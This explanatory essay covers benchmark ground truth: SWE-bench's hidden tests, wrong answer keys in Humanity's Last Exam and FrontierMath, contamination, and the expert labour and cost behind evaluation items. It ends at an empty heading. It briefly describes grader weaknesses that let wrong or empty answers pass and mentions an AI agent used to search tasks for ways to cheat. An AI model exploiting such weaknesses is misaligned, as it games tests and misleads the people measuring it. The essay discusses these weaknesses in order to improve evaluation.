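# Ground truth in AI evaluation: why correct answers and hidden tests are costly to write, and how they are checked

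## What makes an evaluation answer correct

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to a language model to measure what it can do. Each question or task, together with everything needed to grade it, is called an item. Researchers run the model on every item, compare each output with a reference they have agreed in advance to treat as correct, and report the share of outputs that pass. This reference, called the ground truth, may be a stored answer to a chemistry question or a set of programs that test a piece of code.

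AI companies publish benchmark scores with most new models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says such measurements also inform decisions about deployment and safety. It estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a leading coding benchmark, are broken. Ground truth can be wrong because the people who write or select it make mistakes.

### One item, taken apart

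The item django-11099 is short enough to show in full. It comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the public history of 12 open-source Python projects, including Django, a toolkit for building websites.

The prompt is a bug report, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, in which Grosse pointed out that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that ends a line of text. Django checked each name against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The `$` should mark the end of the name, but in Python it also matches just before a final newline. Grosse proposed using `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` instead.

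The environment is Django's code as it stood before the fix, installed with suitable versions of Python and the other software it needs. The model reads the report, edits the code and returns a patch, which is a file listing the lines to remove and add.

The item also has a reference solution, called the gold patch in SWE-bench, which is the change that Django's developers adopted. It replaces `$` with `\Z` in two places and keeps the opening `^`, where Grosse had suggested `\A`. The developer who made the change had checked that `^` and `\A` behave the same here. Both versions are therefore correct, but a program that compared submissions with the gold patch character by character would fail Grosse's.

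SWE-bench therefore grades how code behaves. In Django 4.2, *test_validators.py* runs the username check on lists of names. The check must accept "joe" and "René" and reject "o'connell", as well as "trailingnewline" followed by a newline. The grader is the whole procedure that turns a response into a pass or a fail.

### Four kinds of ground truth

The ground truth for code is usually a set of hidden tests, which the model does not see. For questions, it is usually a stored answer, or answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% scored at least some responses by exact matching, and 40.7% used no other method. Only 17.1% used an AI model as a judge for any part of the scoring, and 13.0% used human raters.

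Exact matching is easy to apply because it requires no judgement during grading, but it can mark correct responses wrong even when the stored answer is right. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab give the example of a grader that accepts "4" and fails "$4.00". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports a real case from CORE-Bench, where the stored answer was 96.124991… and the grader marked 96.12 wrong. A looser rule checks only whether the stored answer appears somewhere in the response. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, warn that such a rule has to handle responses that negate the stored answer or list every possible answer.

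Mathematics allows a third kind of ground truth. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step, so the benchmark's builders must state the theorem correctly but don't need to supply a proof. For open-ended work such as research reports, experts write a rubric that lists the criteria for a good response, and a person or an AI judge decides whether the response meets each one.

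*Grading the Graders* (2026) classifies schemes for checking model reasoning by where their ground truth comes from and what their verdicts guarantee. Stored answers and hidden tests come from human judgement, as rubrics do, but a program applies them mechanically to every model for as long as the benchmark is in use. An error in them is therefore applied to every model, and nobody is reading the responses who might notice it. Most of the known errors are in stored answers and hidden tests, since most published benchmarks use them for grading.

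### How SWE-bench grades a code change

GitHub is a website where many open-source projects keep their code. A user reports a problem there as an issue, and a developer proposes a fix as a pull request. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. From each one, they took the changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path as the hidden tests and the remaining changes as the gold patch.

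Next, Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests twice, first on the old code and then with the gold patch applied. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second were labeled FAIL_TO_PASS, and they show whether a patch fixes the reported problem. Tests that passed both times were labeled PASS_TO_PASS, and they serve as regression tests, which detect whether a patch breaks something that used to work. They discarded candidates that had no FAIL_TO_PASS test or would not install or run. They also tried to remove items whose tests call a function that the gold patch itself introduces, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 items.

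OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model sees only the issue and the old code when it writes its patch. To grade the patch, the grader restores the old code, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the grader tries to repair its formatting, and a second failure scores zero. The patch passes if every test on both lists passes, and a test with no result counts as a failure. There is no partial credit, and *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a half-finished fix gets the same mark as no valid patch.

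SWE-bench items have an average of 9.1 FAIL_TO_PASS tests, but one item has 1,633, and only 40% have more than one. So for most items, whether the model has solved the reported problem is checked by a single test, and the regression tests check whether it has broken anything else.

Running the tests on the gold patch is a useful but narrow safeguard. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task because it proves that the task is solvable and shows that the grader is set up properly. But this check only establishes that the tests can distinguish the old code from one correct fix. It doesn't show how they treat a different correct fix or an incorrect one, because the validation includes neither.

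### False rejection and false acceptance

The same test can produce both false rejections, which are correct responses that the grader marks wrong, and false acceptances, which are wrong responses that it marks correct.

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts players by score, highest first. The prompt doesn't specify how to order tied players. The hidden test's input is Ben with 85, Cleo with 90 and Ana with 90, in that order. The expected output is Cleo, Ana, Ben, because the reference solution happens to leave tied players in their original order. If a model writes a function that lists tied players alphabetically, the function returns Ana, Cleo, Ben and fails the test, even though it meets every requirement in the prompt.

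A second model's function leaves ties alone but compares the scores as text instead of as numbers. Text comparison goes character by character, so it correctly puts 90 above 85 but also puts 85 above 100, because 8 comes after 1. The function passes the test because it returns the three players in the expected order, Cleo, Ana, Ben, but it would put a player who scored 100 at the bottom of the table.

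A better test includes a three-digit score and checks that every player comes back exactly once and that the scores never rise from one line to the next. Ignoring the names and checking only the order of the scores would fix the false rejection, but the test would then accept a function that returns an empty list. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that loosening a strict test can let wrong patches through, so anyone who repairs one has to check both that it accepts correct patches and that it rejects wrong ones.

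Tests in real benchmarks can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 SWE-bench items that human reviewers had screened. The AI judges that Aggarwal and Hu used flagged one item whose tests require a list to be in a particular order after duplicates are removed, although the issue doesn't specify an order. All three human annotators had rated the tests fine, and at least 90% of the leading submissions solved the item anyway, presumably because they happened to produce the expected order. An overly strict test does harm only when a model solves the problem correctly in a different way.

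When a patch must pass every test, one overly strict test among a hundred is enough to reject a correct patch, while a wrong patch is accepted only if all hundred tests miss the mistake. Adding tests therefore tends to reduce false acceptances but creates more chances for false rejections. An error in an answer key often causes both problems at once. If the key lists B for a multiple-choice question whose right answer is C, the grader rejects every correct response and accepts every response of B.

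### The oracle problem

Checking an output requires someone to know what the right output is. Software testers faced this problem decades before anyone graded language models. They use the term "test oracle", which William Howden introduced in 1978, for a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker observed that testing presupposes such an oracle, but that for many programs none is available, or using one would take too much work. People often write a program because they do not know the answer it will compute.

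Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), give the problem a formal shape. Let *D* be the oracle that a tester actually has, and let *G* be an ideal oracle that always gives the right verdict. For any behaviour *a* of the program, write *D(a)* if the tester's oracle accepts it and *G(a)* if it is really correct. Then:

- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*. Everything it accepts is correct, so it commits no false acceptances.
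- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*. It accepts everything correct, so it commits no false rejections.

Test oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete. For a program that squares its input, *G* is easy to state: the output must equal the input times itself. No such formula exists for fixing a username check without disturbing the rest of Django. Barr and colleagues call *G* the "ground truth" and write that it "cannot be known in all but the most trivial cases". Evaluation researchers use the same phrase for their answer key or tests, which are only a *D* in this notation, so it is easy to forget that the key or tests can differ from *G*.

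Some testers check a program's output against a formal specification. Others check it against an earlier version of the program, roughly as SWE-bench's regression tests do. A few faults, such as crashes, are wrong in almost any program. When these checks are not enough, Barr and colleagues write, the final source of the verdict is a person who knows the informal expectations for the program.

Anthropic's criterion for a good task is that two domain experts, working independently, would reach the same pass or fail verdict. Aggarwal and Hu ask their judges to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the task, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. The judges then say whether every correct fix those developers might write would pass. In both cases, correctness depends on what the model was told. A response is correct if it meets the prompt as a competent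 reader would understand it, including conventions that reader would pick up from the surrounding code. The reference solution is one example of a correct response, and others can be correct without matching it. This standard is workable, but it requires judgement, and experts will sometimes disagree about what a competent reader should have inferred.

### Faults that better ground truth would not cure

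An item is defective when its prompt, environment, answer key or tests make its grade unreliable. OpenAI found four main kinds of defect in SWE-Bench Pro: overly strict tests, prompts that omit something the tests require, misleading prompts, and tests that cover too little of the requested feature. Other benchmark problems can be hard to distinguish from defective items by scores alone.

An AI judge may misapply a good rubric. To measure that error separately, *Rubricon* (2026) compares the verdicts of AI judges with those of human experts on more than 3,400 pairs of a response and an expert-written criterion. Its chosen judge, GPT-5 mini, was consistent on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs, but the comparison with experts is still needed because a judge can be consistently wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tests judges similarly on 2,458 cases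 that people have already labelled. A judge that fails can be replaced or given better instructions without changing the experts' criteria.

A benchmark may also grade every response correctly but measure the wrong ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that abilities such as mathematical reasoning are what social scientists call constructs. Nobody can measure a construct directly, as one measures height, so a test has to stand in for it. Bean and colleagues mention school competition problems written for candidates without calculators. The numbers in these problems make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers, even if the answer key is flawless.

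Zhu and colleagues distinguish outcome validity from task validity in evaluations of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools. Outcome validity means that a pass indicates a completed task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. They say τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline customers, lacks task validity. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The correct outcome is an unchanged ticket, which an agent can reach without knowing the airline's rules. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

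Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items or solutions in a model's training data. It depends on the model as well as the item, so the same question can be a fair test of one model but only a test of memory for another. OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash the identifier django-11099 and asked for the task text and the gold patch. The model reproduced the change from `$` to `\Z` in both places, including the line numbers. This doesn't make the username tests any worse at checking a fix, but a pass from that model is weak evidence that it can find and fix a bug.

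Contamination can also hide a defective item. The tests for another Django item, django-14725, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the item, and its written reasoning referred to Django having added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

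## Why reference answers and hidden tests take so much expert labour

Once a benchmark exists, running a model on it takes computing time but little human effort. Producing its answer keys and tests takes many hours of skilled work. The argument that this work is the bottleneck in evaluation has five premises:

1. A useful item must be hard for current models, and few people can write one.
2. A second expert must solve or check each item.
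3. Authors do not notice the assumptions they have left unstated.
4. Many drafts fail, which wastes the work that went into them.
5. Published items leak into training data, so researchers must keep replacing them.

Benchmark builders have described their procedures in enough detail to test each premise.

### Writing questions that models cannot answer

A benchmark stops distinguishing between strong models once they all answer nearly everything correctly. By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. In response, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 much harder questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They had to supply a short answer and a detailed solution with each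 question. A program then put the question to several leading models. If the answer was a number or phrase, every model had to get it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, since it might have guessed.

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The average of $200 per published question is a poor guide to the labour involved, because at least 1,950 of the 2,500 questions won nothing and their writers worked for a place on the paper's author list.

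Mathematics benchmarks show how few people may be able to write the problems. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI built with more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check and that nobody had more than a 1% chance of guessing. Scientific American reports that only a small group of people in the world could write problems for a later, harder set called Tier 4. It also reports that mathematicians earned $7,500 for each Tier 4 problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. To finish the set, Epoch AI brought several dozen mathematicians to a two-day retreat and expected each of them to arrive with a problem based on a technique from their own research.

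However, some questions that models cannot answer are easy to write. *OKBench* (2025) describes a program that turns the previous day's news into multiple-choice questions. On one day, GPT-4.1 wrote 2,350 questions for $2.48 and validated them for another $1.73, a total of less than a fifth of a cent per question. *FinCutBench* (2026) measures how recent a model's financial knowledge is, using questions that other models write. Three experts reviewed 126 questions by GPT-6.1-Sol-High, and at least two approved each one. With a sample of that size, the true share of unsuitable questions could still be about 3%, but few human authors would do better.

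These questions are hard only because the facts are new to the model being tested. The model that writes them is given a news article or financial report that contains the answer. The first premise therefore doesn't apply to every benchmark, but it does apply to benchmarks of reasoning and specialist skill, where no document contains the answer until an expert works it out.

### Why a second expert has to check

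Testing drafts on models makes checking more necessary, because a question with a wrong answer key looks like a very hard question. Suppose 5 of 100 drafts have wrong keys. Models answer 80% of the 95 sound questions correctly, and the organisers discard those 76. They keep the other 19 and all 5 with wrong keys, because a correct answer does not match a wrong key. The error rate has risen from 5% to 21%.

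GPQA (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each checked by other experts during writing. One expert wrote a question, a second tried to answer it and gave feedback, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried the question with full web access, to test whether searching was enough to answer it. The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% excluding slips they recognised afterwards, and the outsiders answered 34%. When a checker and the writer disagree, someone has to work out which of them is wrong.

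Humanity's Last Exam had far more submissions to process. Each question that the models failed to answer correctly received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors and recruited university students to solve a sample of questions in full. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set.

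The same audits show that a single checker is not enough. On a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was about 18% when several reviewers examined each question and its author could reply. It would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence confirming the answer that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper.

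Expert mathematicians also peer-reviewed each FrontierMath problem. Besiroglu and colleagues then arranged second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. That estimate was much too low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Reviewers find only the errors they have the time and skill to detect, and when a problem takes days to solve, checking it thoroughly may take as much work as writing it.

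### How often experts miss errors

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) directly measured how accurately experts check claims in deep research reports, which an AI system writes by searching the literature and combining what it finds. They needed a set of reliably labelled claims to test programs that fact-check such reports.

Researchers recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and education. Each student proposed six research questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. AI systems wrote reports on those questions, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The student then judged whether the literature supported each of 40 claims per report.

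Among these claims the researchers hid 143 whose status they already knew. They made 120 of them by inserting an error, such as a misattributed citation or a conclusion that was too general, into real sentences from the reports. The other 23 were narrow claims that a cited source clearly supported. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

Working without assistance, the students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%. A better baseline than chance is rejecting every claim unread, which would have scored 84% because most of the hidden claims were false. The students got 56 claims wrong, and only 23 of the hidden claims were true, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors. About a month after the annotation ended, the researchers revealed the hidden claims and how they had made them. The students then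 agreed with the intended verdict on 99.3% of the claims, so they could recognise the errors they had missed once someone pointed them out.

The researchers planted most of the errors, chose important and risky claims for checking, and asked for judgements that could require reading several papers, so the 60.8% figure doesn't estimate how many answer keys are wrong. A chemist who checks one self-contained question has an easier job. But the experiment undermines the idea that a label is reliable just because a qualified and motivated person supplied it.

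Hiring more checkers helps if they judge independently. If two checkers each miss 40% of errors, both will miss only 16%. In a pilot study, though, Huang and colleagues found that a second annotator from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, so agreement rose without any gain in accuracy. Even a small mismatch between specialty and topic made annotators slower and more error-prone, as when a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning checked a report on document retrieval systems, or the reverse. The students' accuracy did reach 90.9% after three further rounds in which they reviewed AI agents' verdicts and evidence.

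### Assumptions that authors do not see

An author who tests their own question already knows what it is supposed to mean. If the prompt leaves out a unit or a date, the author fills the gap without noticing and gets the expected answer. Running the tests on the reference solution has the same weakness, because the person who wrote that solution knew what the tests would require.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user noticed that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" After discussing the problem, the developers decided to phase the setting out, so their test checks that using `copy` produces a warning containing a particular sentence about versions 0.22 and 0.24 of the library. A model given only the user's question could reasonably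 make the setting work instead, and even if it added a warning, it would have almost no chance of choosing the same words.

Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the SWE-bench items they examined because the problem statement left out something important. People who write items specifically for a benchmark probably make this mistake less often. The SWE-bench problem statements are bug reports that users wrote for developers who knew the project and could ask them questions, and the users did not know their reports would become test items.

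Tests can also conflict with the instructions in tasks written for a benchmark. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. In one task, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL database query, but the tests required Spark SQL, a different dialect of SQL. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected the mismatch in version 2.1, although people had already reviewed every task in version 2.0.

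A checklist can catch some omissions. More than 50 finance professionals wrote questions for *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark of financial research. They had to state each of the following wherever it affected the answer: the company or other entity, the period or cutoff date, the financial definition, the unit, the output format and the numerical precision. This works well for financial figures, whose possible ambiguities are familiar. It's less useful for a bug report, because nobody can list in advance every design decision that a fix might involve. A reader who hasn't seen the answer is more likely to notice what is missing.

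### How many drafts survive

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. The models failed on about 13,000 of these, which went to human reviewers, and the public benchmark contains 2,500 questions. Fewer than 4 attempts in 100 led to a published question. Some attempts may have been revisions of the same question, and the organisers also kept a private set, so the share of distinct questions accepted was probably higher. Most attempts were screened out automatically, before a reviewer had spent any time on them.

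SWE-bench Verified kept only 500 of the 1,699 items that developers reviewed for it. OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience, each of whom had to pass a test based on 50 items that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers separately reviewed each of the 1,699 items. They rated the problem statement and the tests from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant that the item was unfit for use, and estimated how long a fix would take. This came to 5,097 reviews, or about ten for each item kept.

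The procedure removed 68.3% of the items, but not all of those were defective. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so one objection was enough to remove an item. If each reviewer independently objected to 10% of sound items, this rule would discard 27% of the sound items. OpenAI accepted this loss because it wanted to be confident in the items that remained and had a large stock of existing items to select from. A team that pays for ten hours of writing per draft has more reason to repair a doubtful item than to discard it.

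### Why finished items need replacing

SWE-bench Verified appeared in August 2024, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. One reason was contamination, as OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem statement for at least some items. OpenAI now recommends that companies and universities invest in privately written benchmarks. In one of its own, GDPval, experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, an approach OpenAI describes as resource-intensive.

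Keeping a benchmark's questions secret slows leaks, but outsiders cannot correct questions they cannot see, so a private benchmark has to pay for all of its checking. The mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 problems signed a nondisclosure agreement and could discuss them only on the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and learn the problems from it. Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, relied on public error reports to make up for its short reviews. Users also did much of the work behind Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the AI company Z.AI contributing to the fixes for 11 of the 28 tasks that changed.

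Test items also need repair or replacement for reasons unrelated to training data. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) mention a task in the first version that required downloading a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing how it blocked automated downloads, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. In version 2.0, nine of the 89 tasks depended on outside software or websites that changed after the team built the benchmark. Since the corrections in version 2.1, models have solved every task at least once, so the team will eventually need harder ones.

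### What a usable item costs

A simple calculation combines these factors. Suppose an expert spends 10 hours writing an item, two others spend 5 hours each checking it, everyone earns $100 an hour, and half the items survive. Each draft then takes 20 hours and costs $2,000. Since it takes two drafts to produce one usable item, the item costs $4,000, and a benchmark of 500 items costs $2 million. In general:

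cost per usable item = hourly rate × (writing hours + checking hours) ÷ share of drafts kept

The result depends heavily on the share kept and on when the bad drafts drop out.

| Assumptions | Hours per usable item | Cost per usable item | Cost of 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | $4,000 | $2 million |
| One draft in five survives | 100 | $10,000 | $5 million |
| Half survive, and the rest fail before anyone checks them | 30 | $3,000 | $1.5 million |
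| As above, at $30 an hour | 40 | $1,200 | $600,000 |

Real costs vary even more widely. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for finding documents and images relevant to expert-level questions, needed about 10 minutes of annotation and 4 minutes of validation per question, or $1.63 at the base rate of $7 an hour. Its annotators started from existing questions and proposed answers, so they avoided the most expensive step. Huang and colleagues used more than 400 expert-hours to label 944 claims, an average of at least 25 minutes each, and paid about $30 an hour. The first round of labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time on the main test set, and later rounds of review took the rest.

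Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* reports that human review of Terminal-Bench 2.0 took an average of three hours per task. Across 89 tasks, that is 267 hours, or about $27,000 at $100 an hour, not counting the time spent writing the tasks. The team also had an AI agent look for ways to cheat on each task. 28 tasks still had problems, though some of these arose only later, as outside software changed.

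The expense also affects who controls a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that work on this scale "requires substantial resources" and that Epoch approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It also has the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch withheld to test OpenAI's models independently. Many of the mathematicians did not know about this arrangement when they wrote their problems.

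### Is expert labour really the bottleneck?

However, benchmark items don't always have to be written from scratch. SWE-bench took its items from software projects' existing pull requests, and screening those is much cheaper than writing new tasks. If each of OpenAI's 5,097 reviews took half an hour at $100 an hour, the reviews cost about $255,000, or $510 for each of the 500 items, roughly an eighth of the $4,000 calculated above.

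The screening was not sufficient. OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 items, all of which its o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these items. OpenAI says that catching such problems took "multiple extensive human labeling campaigns". Mining public code therefore saves most of the writing, but someone still has to check whether a project's tests are fair to other correct fixes. Mined items also need replacing more urgently, because public code is the material most likely to be in a model's training data.

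Others think choosing what to measure is the harder problem. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that raising a score is expensive but well understood, while there is no comparable recipe for creating a meaningful benchmark at the frontier. But a good choice of target does not guarantee reliable answers. SWE-bench tests the repair of real bugs, which people value, and its main problems were faulty tests and leaked solutions. Amazon's researchers also knew they wanted to measure whether a program could check the facts in research reports. They expected the program to be the main challenge, but *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* reports that building the benchmark was "at least as hard as building the model".

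Choosing problems also takes expert time. For a newer benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems, three mathematicians judge whether each proposed problem is important enough to include. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that benchmark's main cost is paying mathematicians, because the problems and the programs that check solutions take so much labour to produce.

Producing a problem can cost more than running models on it, contrary to a third objection that paying for model runs is the tighter limit. Epoch runs each model four times per problem, with up to one million tokens of output each time (a token is a word or part of a word). At an assumed price of $30 per million tokens, the output costs at most $120 per problem for each model. A problem that cost $4,000 to produce would therefore remain the larger expense until the 34th model. But every new model adds to the cost of running,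 so running can become the larger expense for a popular benchmark or one with long, complicated tasks.

Correcting a benchmark makes it more expensive to run, because old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. Gabor suggests re-running models only on the changed items. A reader who maintains benchmarks for a living replied that even this is difficult, because agent benchmarks take a long time to run and companies have often withdrawn the older models.

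## Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

An answer key is the simplest kind of ground truth, usually one number, phrase or letter per question, but auditors have found defects in a large share of the questions in some of the hardest benchmarks. Some questions have a false stored answer. Others have several defensible answers or omit a condition that the answer depends on. Sometimes the grader marks a right answer wrong because the model wrote it in a different form.

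### What can go wrong with a key

One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam had a false answer in its key, so a model that solved it correctly would have been marked wrong. The question concerns an exciton, an electron bound to the positively charged gap it has left in a material. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified* and found that the question's writer had confused three different energies. This gave a negative value for the Rydberg energy, which sets how strongly the pair is bound and must be positive. The corrected binding energy is 2 electronvolts in the lowest state. In the standard formula for an exciton in a flat layer, the binding energy of state *n* is proportional to 1/(*n* − ½)², so in the third state it is 25 times smaller, or 0.08 electronvolts.

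Zhai and colleagues also list a computer science question as having a wrong key, but a reader could defend either answer. The question is about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A second model, usually a smaller one, drafts the next few tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects them. What share should it accept if the same model does both jobs? The original key held that the share is less than 1, and Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 1. Their argument is that the main model accepts a drafted token *t* with probability

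min(1, *P*target(*t*) / *P*draft(*t*)),

where the two *P*s are the probabilities that the main model and the drafting model assign to the token. If the models are identical, the ratio is 1 and the main model accepts every token. The question's writer was thinking of real hardware, where drafting and checking run through different routines on the graphics chip. Their rounding errors differ slightly, so the two probabilities don't quite match. An engineer who ran this check might well see a rate just below 1. Unless the question specifies the algorithm or the machine, replacing one answer with the other leaves it ambiguous.

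A single phrase is often enough to make an answer unique. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam and described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026). One sample question in the paper asks for the closed syllables in a verse of the Hebrew Psalms. The question's writer specified the Tiberian tradition of pronunciation and named four scholars whose research the answer should follow. Recent work has changed scholars' understanding of which letters closed a syllable, so without that instruction a student trained on an older account could reasonably give a different answer.

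A physics problem can have more than one correct numerical answer if it leaves out a convention, such as which direction counts as positive. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations. After the final runs, the researchers discovered that two of their prompts had not fully specified the conventions, so they widened the answer key to allow every convention the agents had used. A future model might use a different convention and be marked wrong, so anyone who reuses those two problems has to check the rejected answers by hand.

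A correct answer can also be marked wrong because of its formatting. If the key holds "$5" and the grader compares text exactly, "5 dollars" fails. Question writers try to prevent this by prescribing a form. A chemistry question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for certain reaction steps to be written as [nπ]-con or [nπ]-dis, although "conrotatory, with four electrons" means the same to a chemist as "[4π]-con". The benchmark also uses an AI model, o3-mini, to decide whether two answers are equivalent, such as a decimal and a fraction. This allows many correct answers that exact matching would reject, but o3-mini can also make mistakes.

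Chandra and colleagues wanted to avoid using a judge, but physicists often give their results as formulas, which can be written in many equivalent forms. So they gave the agents a value for each quantity, including some that didn't affect the answer, and asked for numbers. One contributor's question originally asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The final version adds the strength of the interaction, the refractive index and other values, and asks for two rates in electronvolts, in a stated order. FrontierMath similarly has the model submit a short Python function that returns an integer or another mathematical object, and a script checks it. The wording of an answer doesn't affect its grade, though the script can have bugs.

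A question can also rest on a false premise. In another item that Zhai and colleagues repaired, the writer had used incorrect molecular masses for a protein and a lipid, and the resulting equations had no solution. Changing the stored answer would not have fixed the item.

### FrontierMath's growing error count

FrontierMath has the best-documented history of revised error estimates. In November 2024, second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues described this rate as comparable to that of ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled photographs. They planned more expert review and larger bounties for people who found mistakes.

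A year later, the estimated error rate had barely changed. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives 7% as the estimate at the original release and uses 10% as a cautious figure. At the time, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. It counted fatal ambiguities in problem statements as errors, along with faults in the answer key or checking script.

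Epoch needed the cautious figure to estimate how much of the benchmark was still too hard for AI. Between them, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the main part of the benchmark, at least once. Epoch guessed that unlimited attempts would raise the total to no more than 70%. It allowed another 10% for faulty problems and concluded that the remaining 20% or so were probably out of reach. It also gave GPT-5 a hundred more attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them. GPT-5 would be expected to fail whether the problems were too hard or their answer keys were wrong.

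While testing GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set, Epoch AI found faults in two problems. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 should have received credit for both, and three other models or settings for one each.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a systematic, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before it published new scores. It released version 2 on 12 June. The totals and shares below are calculated from the counts in Epoch AI's changelog.

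| Set | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Tier 4 problems are much harder than those in the other tiers, but they were no more likely to be faulty. The faulty ones were apparently harder to repair, since Epoch removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 in the other tiers. Repairing a research-level problem can mean redoing the research, and if the intended result turns out to be false, the problem may be impossible to repair.

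The final share is also higher than the third that the AI-assisted review flagged in May. The review may still have been running when Epoch posted its notice, or the human experts may have found more errors as they checked the flagged problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". On this benchmark, every correct solution fails if the key is off by even one. A wrong answer will almost never match the faulty key by luck, but a model that repeats the author's mistake will pass.

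These numbers undercut the 2025 estimate of what models could not solve. At that time, 125 of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 remained unsolved by any model, and Epoch later corrected or removed 128 problems from those tiers. The two groups certainly differ, since models can solve some problems despite flawed wording. But a 10% allowance for errors was far too small to support a conclusion about the hardest fifth of the benchmark.

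### Why the second reviewers missed so much

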